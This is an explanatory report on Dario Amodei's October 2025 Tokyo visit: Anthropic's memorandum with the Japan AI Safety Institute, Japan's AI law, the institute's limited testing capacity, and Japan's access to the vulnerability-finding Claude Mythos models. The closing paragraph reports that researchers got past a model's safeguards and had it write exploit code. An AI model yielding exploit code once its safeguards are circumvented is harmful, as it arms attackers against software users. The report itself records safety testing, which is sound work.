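# Dario Amodei's October 2025 visit to Tokyo: the interviews, the safety memorandum and Anthropic's Japan office

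## The visit and its background

In the last week of October 2025, Dario Amodei, co-founder and chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, travelled to Tokyo. He opened the company's first Asia-Pacific office, met Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, spoke to Japanese media and signed a Memorandum of Cooperation with the Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), a public body that studies how to test AI systems for safety. At the time, he was in a quarrel with the White House over AI regulation. Japan's new AI law lets companies decide most of what they do about safety.

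### Anthropic in October 2025

Former employees of OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. They included Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, according to a briefing paper by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Anthropic makes Claude, a family of AI models that people use as a chat assistant, as a programming tool and inside other companies' software. The newest versions at the time of the visit were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. On the event page *Tokyo Builder Summit* (2025), Anthropic described itself to Japanese developers as a maker of reliable, interpretable and controllable AI systems and one of the ten most valuable private companies in the United States.

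Two weeks before the trip, on 14 October, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means bending an industry's rules to suit one firm, usually at the expense of smaller rivals. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "frenzy" of state laws that he said was hurting startups. He was responding to Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who had shared an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that Clark described himself in the essay as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration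 in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

Amodei then answered in a written statement on Anthropic's website. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) covered it on 21 October, a week before the Tokyo events. Much of the statement lists common ground with the administration: a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Department of War, public praise for President Trump's AI Action Plan, and agreement with Vice President JD Vance that policy should maximise AI's good uses and minimise the harmful ones. Amodei conceded one disagreement on legislation. Anthropic had opposed a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws because it would have blocked those laws without creating a federal rule to replace them. The Senate had voted the provision down 99 to 1.

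Amodei wrote that he still preferred a single national standard to a patchwork of state laws, but that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. Anthropic had therefore supported SB 53, a California bill that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The bill exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and Amodei cited this exemption in response to the charge of harming startups. He also addressed the objection that state rules would give China the lead, replying that selling American chips to Chinese data centres was the greater danger.

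The exemption is a fair reply on the narrow point, since a small company has nothing to comply with. It is a weaker reply to the other half of Sacks's accusation, that Anthropic's warnings about AI serve its commercial interest, which a statement from the company's own chief executive could hardly settle. The dispute continued after the trip. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) reports that Amodei met administration officials and senators in Washington on 4 December.

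### Safety institutes, the Hiroshima process and Japan's AI law

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests AI models or works out how others should test them. Britain and the United States set up the first ones after an international summit in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. The most demanding part of the job is pre-release testing, in which outside experts examine a model before its developer releases it. Institutes also build benchmarks, write guides and help to draft technical standards. In early 2026 Japan's Cabinet Office compared the three institutes in the slide deck *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応*. The British institute had more than 200 staff and had started with £100 million. The American one had about 30 people, on 2024 figures, and agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test frontier models before release. Japan's institute, Japan AISI, had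 31 people, including some who also held posts elsewhere, and had mostly produced guides for companies, for instance on red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weak points. By the time Amodei reached Tokyo, the British body had become the AI Security Institute, in February 2025, and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in June, as their governments turned towards security and, in the American case, competitiveness.

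The Hiroshima AI Process is a voluntary international framework for advanced AI that Japan started in 2023 while chairing the G7, a group of large democracies. That year the G7 agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Since February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has run a reporting system in which developers describe how they follow the code. Countries can support the process by joining its Friends Group, formed in May 2024, and companies and other organisations can join its Partners' Community, formed in February 2025.

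Japan's own AI law is similar in character. Parliament passed the law, which lawyers call the AI Promotion Act for short, on 28 May 2025, and most of it took effect on 4 June. The motive was largely economic. The Cabinet Office's one-page summary, *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, described Japan as "lagging behind in AI development and use" and set the aim of making it the friendliest place to develop and use AI. Most of the articles assign duties to the government, which must draw up a national AI plan, issue guidelines in line with international norms, study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice.

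Japan's AI Promotion Act requires little of companies. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, businesses need only "endeavor to cooperate" with government measures, a common best-efforts duty in Japanese legislation. The English version in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025) is firmer, saying they "must cooperate". The difference matters less because the Act sets no penalty and prohibits no type of AI system. However, the government can put pressure on a company's reputation by publishing its name if it violates its obligations, as Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* explains. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses and carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. No article of the Japanese law obliges a developer to hand over a model for testing before release, so Japan AISI's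 access to unreleased models depends on the agreements developers are willing to sign.

### The visit day by day

The first public event was the Builder Summit, a gathering for people who make software with Claude, on the afternoon of Tuesday 28 October. Anthropic held it for invited guests at Happo-en, a garden venue in Tokyo, and livestreamed it for everyone else. Amodei and his co-founder Ben Mann were scheduled to appear from 1:45 to 3 p.m. for a keynote and conversation. Anthropic engineers then led workshops on building and instructing AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) and on the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside data and tools. Three Japanese developers, one a freelancer and two from young companies, were to discuss how they used Claude. In its account of the week, Anthropic wrote that it had met "more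 than 150 startups and founders" there, a figure that counts companies and people together.

On Wednesday 29 October Amodei visited Takaichi at the Prime Minister's Office. She had just become prime minister, and her cabinet had first met late in the evening of 21 October, according to the minutes, *初閣議及び閣僚懇談会議事録* (2025), from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan. *Courtesy Call from Anthropic CEO Amodei* (2025), the official notice of the visit, is a single sentence giving the date, the place and the two names. A slide deck that Japan's Cabinet Office prepared some months later, for a discussion of how to strengthen Japan AISI, gives more detail. Kimi Onoda, the minister responsible for AI strategy, and Akiko Murakami, the head of Japan AISI, also attended the meeting. Murakami was there because of the memorandum, which her institute and Anthropic signed the same day to share information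 and good practice on evaluating AI models.

Takaichi thanked Anthropic for its cooperation towards trustworthy AI in Japan, naming safety work with Japan AISI, the use of AI in government, and support for startups. She then said she hoped for further investment, such as a development base in Japan. Her term, *kaihatsu kyoten*, means a site where people develop technology, so an office that sells and supports an existing product would not obviously qualify. The slide gives only her side of the conversation, so it doesn't show whether Amodei promised anything in return.

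Anthropic wrote that Amodei also addressed members of the "LDP Digitization Headquarters Committee" that week, but did not give the day. The LDP is Takaichi's Liberal Democratic Party, and the committee is probably its headquarters for promoting a digital society. That headquarters' subcommittee on AI called in December 2025 for a much larger Japan AISI, but no source connects the proposal with Amodei's talk.

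The evidence that Amodei met the digital minister is weaker. It comes from a 29 October post on Anthropic's social media account, relayed by *Anthropic Opens First APAC Office in Tokyo* (2025) on Blockchain.News, a site that mixes company news with trading tips. According to the post, Amodei met both Takaichi and "Digital Minister Matsumoto" to discuss how Claude could support Japan's digital transformation. This must be Hisashi Matsumoto, since the cabinet's other Matsumoto, Yohei, was education minister. Jiji Press' *New Digital Minister Seeks National Debate on Medical Data Use* (2025) confirms that Hisashi Matsumoto had taken office in October. Anthropic's longer announcement does not mention the meeting. It very likely took place, but its date is unconfirmed.

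That week, Anthropic also extended its partnership with the Mori Art Museum in Tokyo. The two had already worked together on *Machine Love*, an exhibition about video games, AI and contemporary art. The new partnership was to be long-term, starting with *Roppongi Crossing 2025*, the eighth in a series of surveys of Japanese contemporary art that the museum began in 2004.

### Joining the Hiroshima process

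Anthropic also joined the Partners' Community of the Hiroshima AI Process, although its announcement said it had "joined the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group this week". The Friends Group is made up of governments. *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025), a notice of 29 October from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists its members as 57 countries and the European Union. The notice lists Anthropic in the Partners' Community, as one of ten organisations to have joined since February, together with Adobe, the World Economic Forum and the United Nations Development Programme. Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI were on the same list, so Anthropic was catching up with its competitors. The company's description of the Hiroshima process as a framework "we signed in 2023" is also inexact, since by the ministry's account the G7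 agreed on the principles and the code that year.

Membership brought light duties. In March 2026 the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026), which had grown to 66 countries and regions with 38 partner organisations, adopted an action plan in Tokyo, to be carried out "on a voluntary basis". Anthropic signed up for seminars or roundtables on AI governance and for sharing information online about AI governance and use. Its entry in the plan's annex describes publications it already maintained: safety test results for its models, an index of how people use AI, and its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling increasingly capable models, on which it reports through the OECD system. By comparison, Adobe and the European nonprofit SaferAI each proposed a specific event with a rough date.

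### Washington, Seoul and Bengaluru

Amodei's visit coincided with President Trump's. On the morning of 28 October, a few hours before the Builder Summit opened, Takaichi received Trump for about 90 minutes of talks, a signing ceremony and lunch, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Japan-U.S. Summit Meeting, Signing Ceremony, and Japan-U.S. Working Lunch (Summary)* (2025). The same day, Onoda and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed the *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025) for the governments of Japan and the United States. The memorandum covers fields ranging from AI and quantum computing to fusion and space. It creates no legally binding obligations and commits neither side to spending money.

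In one clause, the two governments say they intend to continue "advancing and refocusing" the partnership between Japan AISI and CAISI, to promote AI innovation through a secure and trustworthy AI ecosystem. The areas of work include measurement methods and industry standards. Japan AISI therefore featured in two memoranda on consecutive days, the first between the governments and the second with Anthropic. Onoda signed the first and attended the meeting with Amodei on the day of the second. The US–Japan text does not mention Anthropic, and Anthropic's announcement does not mention that text, so Trump's visit may have fallen in the same week as Amodei's by chance.

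Anthropic (2025) linked the Tokyo office to its other plans in Asia on 23 October, when it announced that it would open an office in Seoul in early 2026, its third in the region, and that unnamed company leaders would visit the city the following week. It already counted Tokyo and Bengaluru as "new offices", although Tokyo did not open until the following week, when Anthropic still expected to open Bengaluru in the coming months. The Seoul office took longer than planned. Anthropic (2026) announced its opening on 17 June 2026, along with a memorandum on AI safety with South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT.

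## What Amodei told Nikkei and other Japanese media

No text was available of any interview Amodei gave Nikkei or another Japanese outlet during the visit, or of his Builder Summit talk, so this account of his views is based on Anthropic's announcement of the Tokyo office and on what he said elsewhere around that time. The announcement quoted him as saying that "technology and human progress are not in tension, but advance together". He called this a "Japanese notion of the purpose of technology" and gave it as the reason Anthropic saw Japan as "a vital hub for growing our business".

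In these remarks Amodei described a commercial role for Japan. He didn't mention safety, regulation or how soon AI would become much more capable, although he had written about regulation at length the week before. He was similarly upbeat in an earlier Anthropic announcement about hiring in Japan, which quoted him on the "extraordinary organic adoption" of Claude there. The Builder Summit talk may also have been mostly about products, since the event page advertised the leadership's view of the product roadmap and the latest research to developers.

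### Augmentation and the jobs warning

Hidetoshi Tojo, who runs Anthropic in Japan, said in the Tokyo announcement that the most successful uses of AI "enhance human capabilities rather than replace them". In May 2025, Amodei had warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. In September, he told reporters in Washington that Anthropic would push for a federal policy on job automation. Elected leaders "need to start thinking about it", he said, according to Semafor's *Anthropic presses lawmakers on AI's economic impact* (2025).

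The two messages are technically compatible. Tojo was describing what works for companies now, while Amodei was forecasting how more capable systems would affect employment. A company could benefit from a tool that helps its current staff and still hire fewer junior employees the next year. But some examples in the announcement don't fit Tojo's description well. Rakuten was using Claude for autonomous coding, and at Classmethod, a cloud services firm, Claude had generated 99% of the code for a recent project. In these cases Claude does much of the task itself, and whether anyone loses a job depends on how the company uses the time saved.

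Amodei made a similar argument in a long interview in June 2026, according to a Chinese digest, 虎嗅网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代：AI指数级增长中的安全红线与文明契约* (2026). He again expected large-scale disruption of the job market. He wanted economic policy prepared in advance, and he wanted companies to avoid mass unemployment by doing more with the same resources. This partly reconciles the two messages, but it makes augmentation a choice that companies might need to be pushed towards, whereas Tojo had presented it as what successful companies already do. None of Amodei's quoted remarks from Tokyo address the question.

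### The forecasts and the later record

The one-to-five-year window for the jobs warning runs from May 2026 to May 2030. By December 2026 nothing close to half of entry-level office jobs had disappeared, so the fastest version of the forecast did not come true, but the slower versions can't be judged yet. Amodei had said only that it "could" happen, which makes the warning hard to refute at any date. In the June 2026 interview he again said one to five years, which put the end of the window about a year later. In the Chinese digest he also speaks of "a large number" of entry-level jobs rather than half, though that may be the digest's wording.

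He was more cautious about money. On 3 December 2025, at the New York Times DealBook Summit, he suggested that some AI companies were taking too much risk by committing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. Data centres can take years to set up, and he saw "uncertainty in how quickly the economic value is going to grow", as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) reports. Anthropic's own revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, far beyond what the company had expected, according to 虎嗅网, though this doesn't settle whether its competitors had overcommitted.

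His tone on capabilities soon became much darker than it had been in Tokyo. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a 38-page essay from January 2026 in which he warned of an imminent "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly and intelligently. In June, Gwak (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Reach 'Genius' Level Within 2 Years* a forecast that runs to June 2028, though "genius" is loose enough that people may disagree even then about whether it came true.

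### Building what he warns about

An obvious objection is that Amodei calls for rules on a technology he is racing to build. He conceded part of this within weeks of the Tokyo trip. He told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making the decisions about AI and, asked who had elected him, answered "no one" (Fortune, 2025). By June 2026 he was calling for government intervention, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI* (2026). The Japanese trade site クラウド Watch covered his proposal for safety rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, the American aviation regulator, in *【海外テックWatch】 AIを作った者が自らへの縛りを求める Anthropic CEOの異端の提言* (2026). The headline describes it as a heretical proposal from someone who built AI and wants restraints on himself.

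In the June interview that 虎嗅网 summarises, Amodei argued that trustworthy companies should set standards together and get the less trustworthy ones to follow. Anthropic had held back Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own, because defences were not ready. The model had found 271 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Amodei said the delay had cost the company money. He put the chance that AI leads to a collapse of civilisation at 10% to 25%, and said Anthropic's measures could lower the risk but not remove it.

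The Mythos delay is his best evidence, since Anthropic gave something up by holding back. But his argument also assumes that others would build the technology anyway and that they would copy Anthropic's caution more than its speed. If a strong new Claude mainly makes competitors hurry, one careful company may not reduce the overall risk. Compulsory rules would help, and in the same interview Amodei said governments should require testing and audits of highly capable models before release. He did not ask Japan for such a rule in his quoted remarks in Tokyo.

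## The memorandum with the Japan AI Safety Institute

In the memorandum of 29 October 2025, Anthropic and Japan AISI agreed to share what they know about evaluating AI models. Anthropic took on far less than the compulsory testing that Amodei called for in June 2026. Neither side appears to have published the full text, so this account of the terms relies on short summaries by Japan AISI, Anthropic and Japan's Cabinet Office.

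### The terms

The memorandum is meant to advance the science of AI evaluation, according to Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025). The two sides agreed to exchange information and best practices on methods "for companies to evaluate" the capabilities, limitations and risks of AI models, and to keep exchanging views on trends and future developments in AI. The words "for companies" suggest that developers would do the testing while Japan AISI helped to improve the methods. That fits the institute's main products, which were guides for companies.

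The summaries differ on whether the two sides would build anything together. Japan AISI's English version says they would "support collaboration on the exploration of internationally applicable tools and benchmarks". (A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks for comparing models.) Its Japanese version mentions support for studying common standards that could apply internationally, but not tools or benchmarks. In slides from January 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office listed the "development" of tools and benchmarks as one of three areas of cooperation. Anthropic mentioned only collaborating on evaluation methods and monitoring trends.

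Supporting collaboration on exploration is a much weaker commitment than delivering a tool. The weaker wording is probably closer to the memorandum's text, because Japan AISI signed the document, while the Cabinet Office was condensing it into three bullet points.

None of the summaries mentions pre-release testing or access to unreleased models. A short summary could have left this out, but that would be odd, since access was the main news when the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024) reports that those agreements set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. They were also memoranda, so a memorandum with Japan could have included a similar promise.

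The summaries also give no duration, budget or deadline, and don't specify whether the memorandum is binding. It very likely isn't, since the US–Japan memorandum signed the day before created no legal obligations. Anthropic's later memorandum with Australia, which the Australian Government (2026) published in full, is also "not intended to have legal effect". If the Japanese one is similar, either side could let the cooperation lapse without breaking any obligation.

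### What Japan AISI could do at the time

In its January slides, the Cabinet Office wrote that Japan AISI lacked the research resources and organisation to build evaluation tools or run evaluations itself, because it was short of staff and money. The supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 had provided 380 million yen, about a fiftieth of the British institute's founding budget, though a single year's supplement and a founding budget are not quite comparable. The British institute also had about 90 specialists, privileged access to leading AI models and priority access to computing power.

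Japan AISI relied on others for technical work. The National Institute of Informatics, a public research body, prepared data for making the output of Japanese-language models safer, which Japan AISI shared with other countries under its own name. The electronics company NEC and other contractors built a tool that automatically checks whether a model produces harmful content. Japan AISI was not examining models for backdoors, which are hidden weaknesses that let someone control a system, or for attempts to steer users' beliefs. The economy ministry, METI, reached a similar verdict that month. Its *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026) blamed weak staffing and funding since the institute's foundation.

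This verdict is a little harsh. The same Cabinet Office slides credit Japan AISI with leading the work on joint testing in the international network of safety institutes. Japan AISI's annual report, *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), also describes a free, open-source evaluation tool that the institute released in September 2025, a month before Amodei's visit. The tool turns the institute's guides into test items and datasets that companies can adapt to their own systems. About ten companies then joined a task force to suggest improvements. Both bodies had reasons to slant their accounts, since the Cabinet Office was arguing for expansion and the institute was reporting on its own year. But the annual report also describes the ability to evaluate models independently as a future goal.

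Early access to a new Claude model would have been of limited use to an institute in this position. That may be why the two sides limited the memorandum to methods, though neither has given a reason.

Japan's lack of a law on model access explains less than it may seem to, since Britain has no such law either. The British institute cannot compel companies to share models and depends on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. It has still found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release. The EU's AI Office has the legal power to demand documents and request access to models, but it has struggled to get them, including for Claude Mythos, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*.

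Anthropic's work with the American and British institutes began with consultations and grew into continuing tests of the company's systems at various stages of development, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). In November 2024 the two institutes carried out their first joint evaluation, of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic cited in its Tokyo announcement as an example of how international bodies could advance evaluation together. Anthropic's work with Japan AISI might also move from consultation to testing, but the American institute had a written agreement on access from 2024 and Japan AISI, as far as the summaries show, did not.

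By late 2026 neither older institute was a secure model to copy. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that the British institute's way of working had been "under threat", and they want it to prove its value beyond its ties with the leading developers. The American centre was tiny, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

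### The expansion

On 19 December 2025, less than two months after the signing, Takaichi told her ministers to enlarge Japan AISI. They were to aim for 200 staff, on a par with Britain, and to recruit from every ministry, from industry and from universities. The same day, the ruling party's AI subcommittee called for 60 staff as a first step. It also wanted the institute to pay specialists more than civil servants earn and to sign cooperation agreements with the world's main developers.

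The subcommittee's larger aim was for developers around the world to commission Japan AISI to evaluate frontier models before release. The institute would at first work with other public agencies and private companies on these evaluations, and later do the technical work itself. Participation would be voluntary, so a company that already gives the British and American institutes early access would need a reason to add a third. The most obvious reason is testing in Japanese.

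The supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 already provided 8.8 billion yen to begin this work, about 23 times the amount in the previous year's supplement, and the subcommittee urged the government to use it properly. The Cabinet Office planned to spend it on test facilities and computing power, methods for checking Japanese-language output, guidelines for AI agents, and the safety of robots that work alongside people. One item concerns evaluating frontier models in advance, but it funds a study of how to do this rather than a testing programme.

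The Cabinet Office's more detailed plan, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）*, came in April 2026 and was slower than Takaichi's order. Its roadmap leads to 60 staff in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028, but has no date for 200. To speed this up, the Cabinet Office was asking ministries to lend 13 officials, who would arrive by about July and stay for one or two years. It wanted five for matters such as industry guidelines and certification, three for administration and three for AI security, though few of these jobs involve testing frontier models.

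The same plan contains the clearest official link between the memorandum and testing. Once Japan AISI has built a test environment, it is to assess whether people could misuse frontier AI for serious harm. The plan gives new products from companies with memoranda as an example of what the institute would assess. The annual report, published a week earlier, lists only one such company, Anthropic. The Cabinet Office did not specify whether the institute would get access to these products before release, and it presented the whole task as future work.

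Hiring had made little progress by the spring. Japan AISI put its staff at about 30 in March 2026, and complained in the annual report that limits on public-sector pay made it hard to recruit when AI specialists were scarce. Murakami, its director, repeated the figure in a talk on 21 May, *JAI-Trust* (村上, 2026), and said the next step was 60. Japan AISI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026), an overview from 1 July, gives no headcount but shows that three groups have replaced the six teams. Two of the groups deal with evaluation research and safety verification.

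No later figures for staff or budget have been found, so it is unclear how close the institute was to 60 staff by December 2026. The target was not yet overdue, since Japan's fiscal year ends on 31 March.

### The OpenAI memorandum

Japan AISI signed a memorandum with OpenAI on 29 May 2026. It covers safety evaluation, benchmarks, cybersecurity and industry-specific safety questions, according to Japan AISI's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026). The summaries of Anthropic's memorandum don't mention cybersecurity. The industry-specific questions suit Japan AISI, which was planning separate benchmarks for healthcare, robotics, finance and education.

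OpenAI's memorandum covers a wider range of subjects than Anthropic's, but its commitments are looser. Anthropic agreed to exchange information and best practices, while OpenAI agreed to "explore opportunities for cooperation" and to exchange views. Neither summary mentions pre-release testing, although both companies had agreed in 2024 to give the American institute early access.

Cybersecurity was probably added more because of when the memorandum was signed than because of which company signed it. Eight days before the signing, Murakami had cited Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude Mythos when arguing that someone needed to test what such models could do in a cyberattack. She noted that the British institute was already testing various models. Anthropic had signed in October 2025, before Mythos made the issue urgent.

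### Anthropic's agreements elsewhere in the region

Japan's memorandum came before Anthropic's agreements with Australia, South Korea and Singapore, and it is the only one of the four that a safety institute signed. Anthropic signed the other three with government departments or ministries, and those agreements cover more subjects.

Amodei signed the Australian memorandum on 1 April 2026 with Tim Ayres, the minister for industry and science. One clause provides for technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute and similar bodies. Much of the rest covers economic policy, including data centres, energy supply, skills and startups. Anthropic was also to explore expanding its presence there. The Australian Government said explicitly that it was not promising special treatment in public contracts, grants or regulation.

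The Australian agreement is also a reason to be careful with summaries. Anthropic said it would join safety and security evaluations in Australia, and GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026) added that this mirrored the company's arrangements in the United States, Britain and Japan. But the signed Australian text doesn't mention joint evaluations, though it allows for "collaborations" with safety institutes, which could include them. The Japanese summaries don't mention joint evaluations either, so GovTech Review's comparison is weak evidence that Anthropic promised any to Japan.

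South Korea's June 2026 memorandum is more concrete. Anthropic said it would work with the Korea AI Safety Institute on evaluating the safety of models in Korean and exchange information with the government on cyber threats involving AI. No summary of the 2025 memorandum includes a Japanese equivalent, though it would have been an obvious project for Japan AISI given the plans for its new budget.

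Amodei's co-founder Ben Mann signed the Singapore memorandum in October 2026. According to Constantin, it provides for technical exchanges on model evaluation, testing standards and incident response, and came without an investment figure. Incident response, meaning what to do when an AI system causes harm or someone misuses it, is another subject the Japanese summaries don't mention. Both the Korean and Singaporean agreements go beyond the exchange of methods that Anthropic and Japan AISI announced in Tokyo.

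### Results so far

Japan AISI's annual report of March 2026 and its July overview mention no joint evaluation, tool or report with Anthropic. The annual report lists the memorandum among the year's international activities and largely repeats the original announcement. In a later passage on how the British and American institutes work with companies, Japan AISI wrote, five months after signing with Anthropic, that Japan, too, needed to seek cooperation for safety evaluations. The July overview doesn't mention Anthropic. Whether the two produced anything between July and December 2026 is unknown.

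They could have exchanged information as promised without leaving a public record. The annual report mentions discussions with unnamed overseas AI companies, and Anthropic may well have been one of them. A private exchange would fulfil most of what the summaries describe, but outsiders couldn't judge its value.

In June 2026, the Japanese government released a draft revision of its national AI plan, about six months after adopting the original. The draft calls for closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers on risks such as misuse, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. In the draft, officials also warned of a growing danger from cyberattacks, with advanced models such as Claude Mythos in mind.

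## The Japan office and its first year

Anthropic's stated reasons for choosing Tokyo as its first office in Asia were mostly commercial. When it appointed Hidetoshi Tojo to run the Japanese business, some months before the office opened, it pointed to large companies already using Claude. Tojo said Japanese firms were quickly building generative AI into important operations but wanted it to be safe and trustworthy, which he thought would favour Anthropic. These reasons support opening an office in Japan but don't explain why Anthropic chose Tokyo before Seoul or Singapore.

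Tojo came from Snowflake, an American data company, where he had built the Japanese operation from nothing. He had also led teams at Google Cloud Japan and at Microsoft in the United States and Japan. His main task at Anthropic was to hire local staff who knew the market and could meet the standards Japanese customers expect. The office was also meant to work with policymakers, universities, the creative industries, and Amazon and Google, whose cloud services offer Claude. The plan didn't mention developing models in Tokyo.

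### The claims made at the opening

The figures in the opening announcement all came from Anthropic or its customers. Anthropic said its run-rate revenue in Asia-Pacific had grown more than tenfold in a year. Run-rate revenue projects a full year's income from a short recent period, often a month. Anthropic gave no separate figure for Japan and no starting amount, so the regional rise could have been from $1 million to $10 million or from $100 million to $1 billion. Fast growth is plausible, though, since the company's worldwide run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026, according to The News International's *Anthropic hires 8 for Asia-Pacific data center expansion* (2026).

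Anthropic also said that Japan ranked in the top 25% of countries for AI adoption. The ranking comes from its Economic Index, which the company compiles from the use of its own products, so it is better evidence about the use of Claude than about the use of AI in general. The top quarter could include nearly fifty countries, and Japan could be among them while trailing most other rich economies. That would fit the Japanese government's complaint in 2025 that the country was lagging in AI use.

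The customer results are hard to assess. According to the announcement, Nomura Research Institute, a consulting and IT company, had cut document analysis from hours to minutes "while maintaining precision", but no error rate is given. Panasonic had put Claude into its business operations and consumer products, but the announcement doesn't report the results. Anthropic reported a dramatic improvement in developers' productivity at Rakuten, an online retail and finance group, without giving a figure.

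Classmethod reported a tenfold productivity gain and said Claude had generated 99% of the code in a recent project. The 99% is presumably a share of lines, though the announcement doesn't define it. It doesn't measure the time people spent deciding what Claude should write, checking the output and having Claude redo the parts that were wrong. It also counts a routine line the same as a difficult one, and it comes from a single project, which may not have been typical.

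The 99% figure doesn't explain the tenfold gain either. Suppose developers spend 40% of a project writing code and the rest on design, review, testing and meetings. If Claude cut the writing time to zero, the project would still take 60% as long, a gain of about 1.7 times (1 ÷ 0.6). A tenfold gain would require the whole project to take a tenth of the original time. Either Claude sped up most of the other work too, or Classmethod was measuring something narrower, such as lines of code per developer.

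Later partnerships are easier to confirm, because the Japanese partners announced them as well. On 23 April 2026 NEC became Anthropic's first global partner based in Japan, according to NEC's *Shaping the future of AI* (2026). The partnership Hitachi announced on 19 May includes work on physical AI, meaning AI that operates robots and other machines. Anthropic held another developer event in Tokyo, *Code with Claude Tokyo* (2026), on 10 June, with most sessions in English. No figures have been found for the Tokyo office's staff or Anthropic's revenue in Japan.

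### How Japan got access to Claude Mythos

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but let about 50 organisations, none of them a Japanese company, use the model to find and repair flaws in important software under the Project Glasswing programme.

Japan's finance ministry and financial regulator responded quickly. On 24 April Satsuki Katayama, the minister responsible for both, met the governor of the Bank of Japan and the heads of the three megabanks, MUFG, Mizuho and Sumitomo Mitsui. She told them the threat was "already upon us", according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026). She also announced a working group of 36 organisations, including the Japanese units of Anthropic and OpenAI, to find weak points in the financial system, strengthen its defences and draft emergency plans.

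The banks sought access to Mythos through the US Treasury. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the three banks in Tokyo on 12 May. The American side signalled that it would consider their request positively, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. A source quoted in Reuters' *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (2026) expected access by the end of the month.

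Three days later Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, met Masaaki Taira, who chairs the ruling party's cybersecurity headquarters. Jiji Press' *Anthropic Executive Vows to Cooperate with Japan on Mythos* reports that, according to Taira, Sellitto said the company hoped to cooperate fully with Japan's measures against cyberattacks. Taira's account includes nothing about who would get the model or when.

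The White House opposed Anthropic's plans to expand Mythos in Japan, according to Nikkei Asia's *Anthropic eyes Japan expansion for Mythos AI, opposed by White House*. The Next Web's *Mythos goes to Tokyo* also mentions reports in May that the White House was blocking additions to the partner list. No EU government had access at the time. This is hard to reconcile with Bessent's meeting in Tokyo. Perhaps the White House objected to a broad expansion but would allow exceptions for particular allies, or perhaps the Treasury and the White House disagreed.

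On 2 June, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Katayama said the Japanese government and several financial institutions were among them, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026). She didn't specify which government bodies. New members had to meet security requirements before they could use the model, as Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* explains. On 8 June, Hitachi (2026) announced that it had joined to look for flaws in its software for energy and other infrastructure.

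### The June order

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with strong safeguards, went on general sale. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

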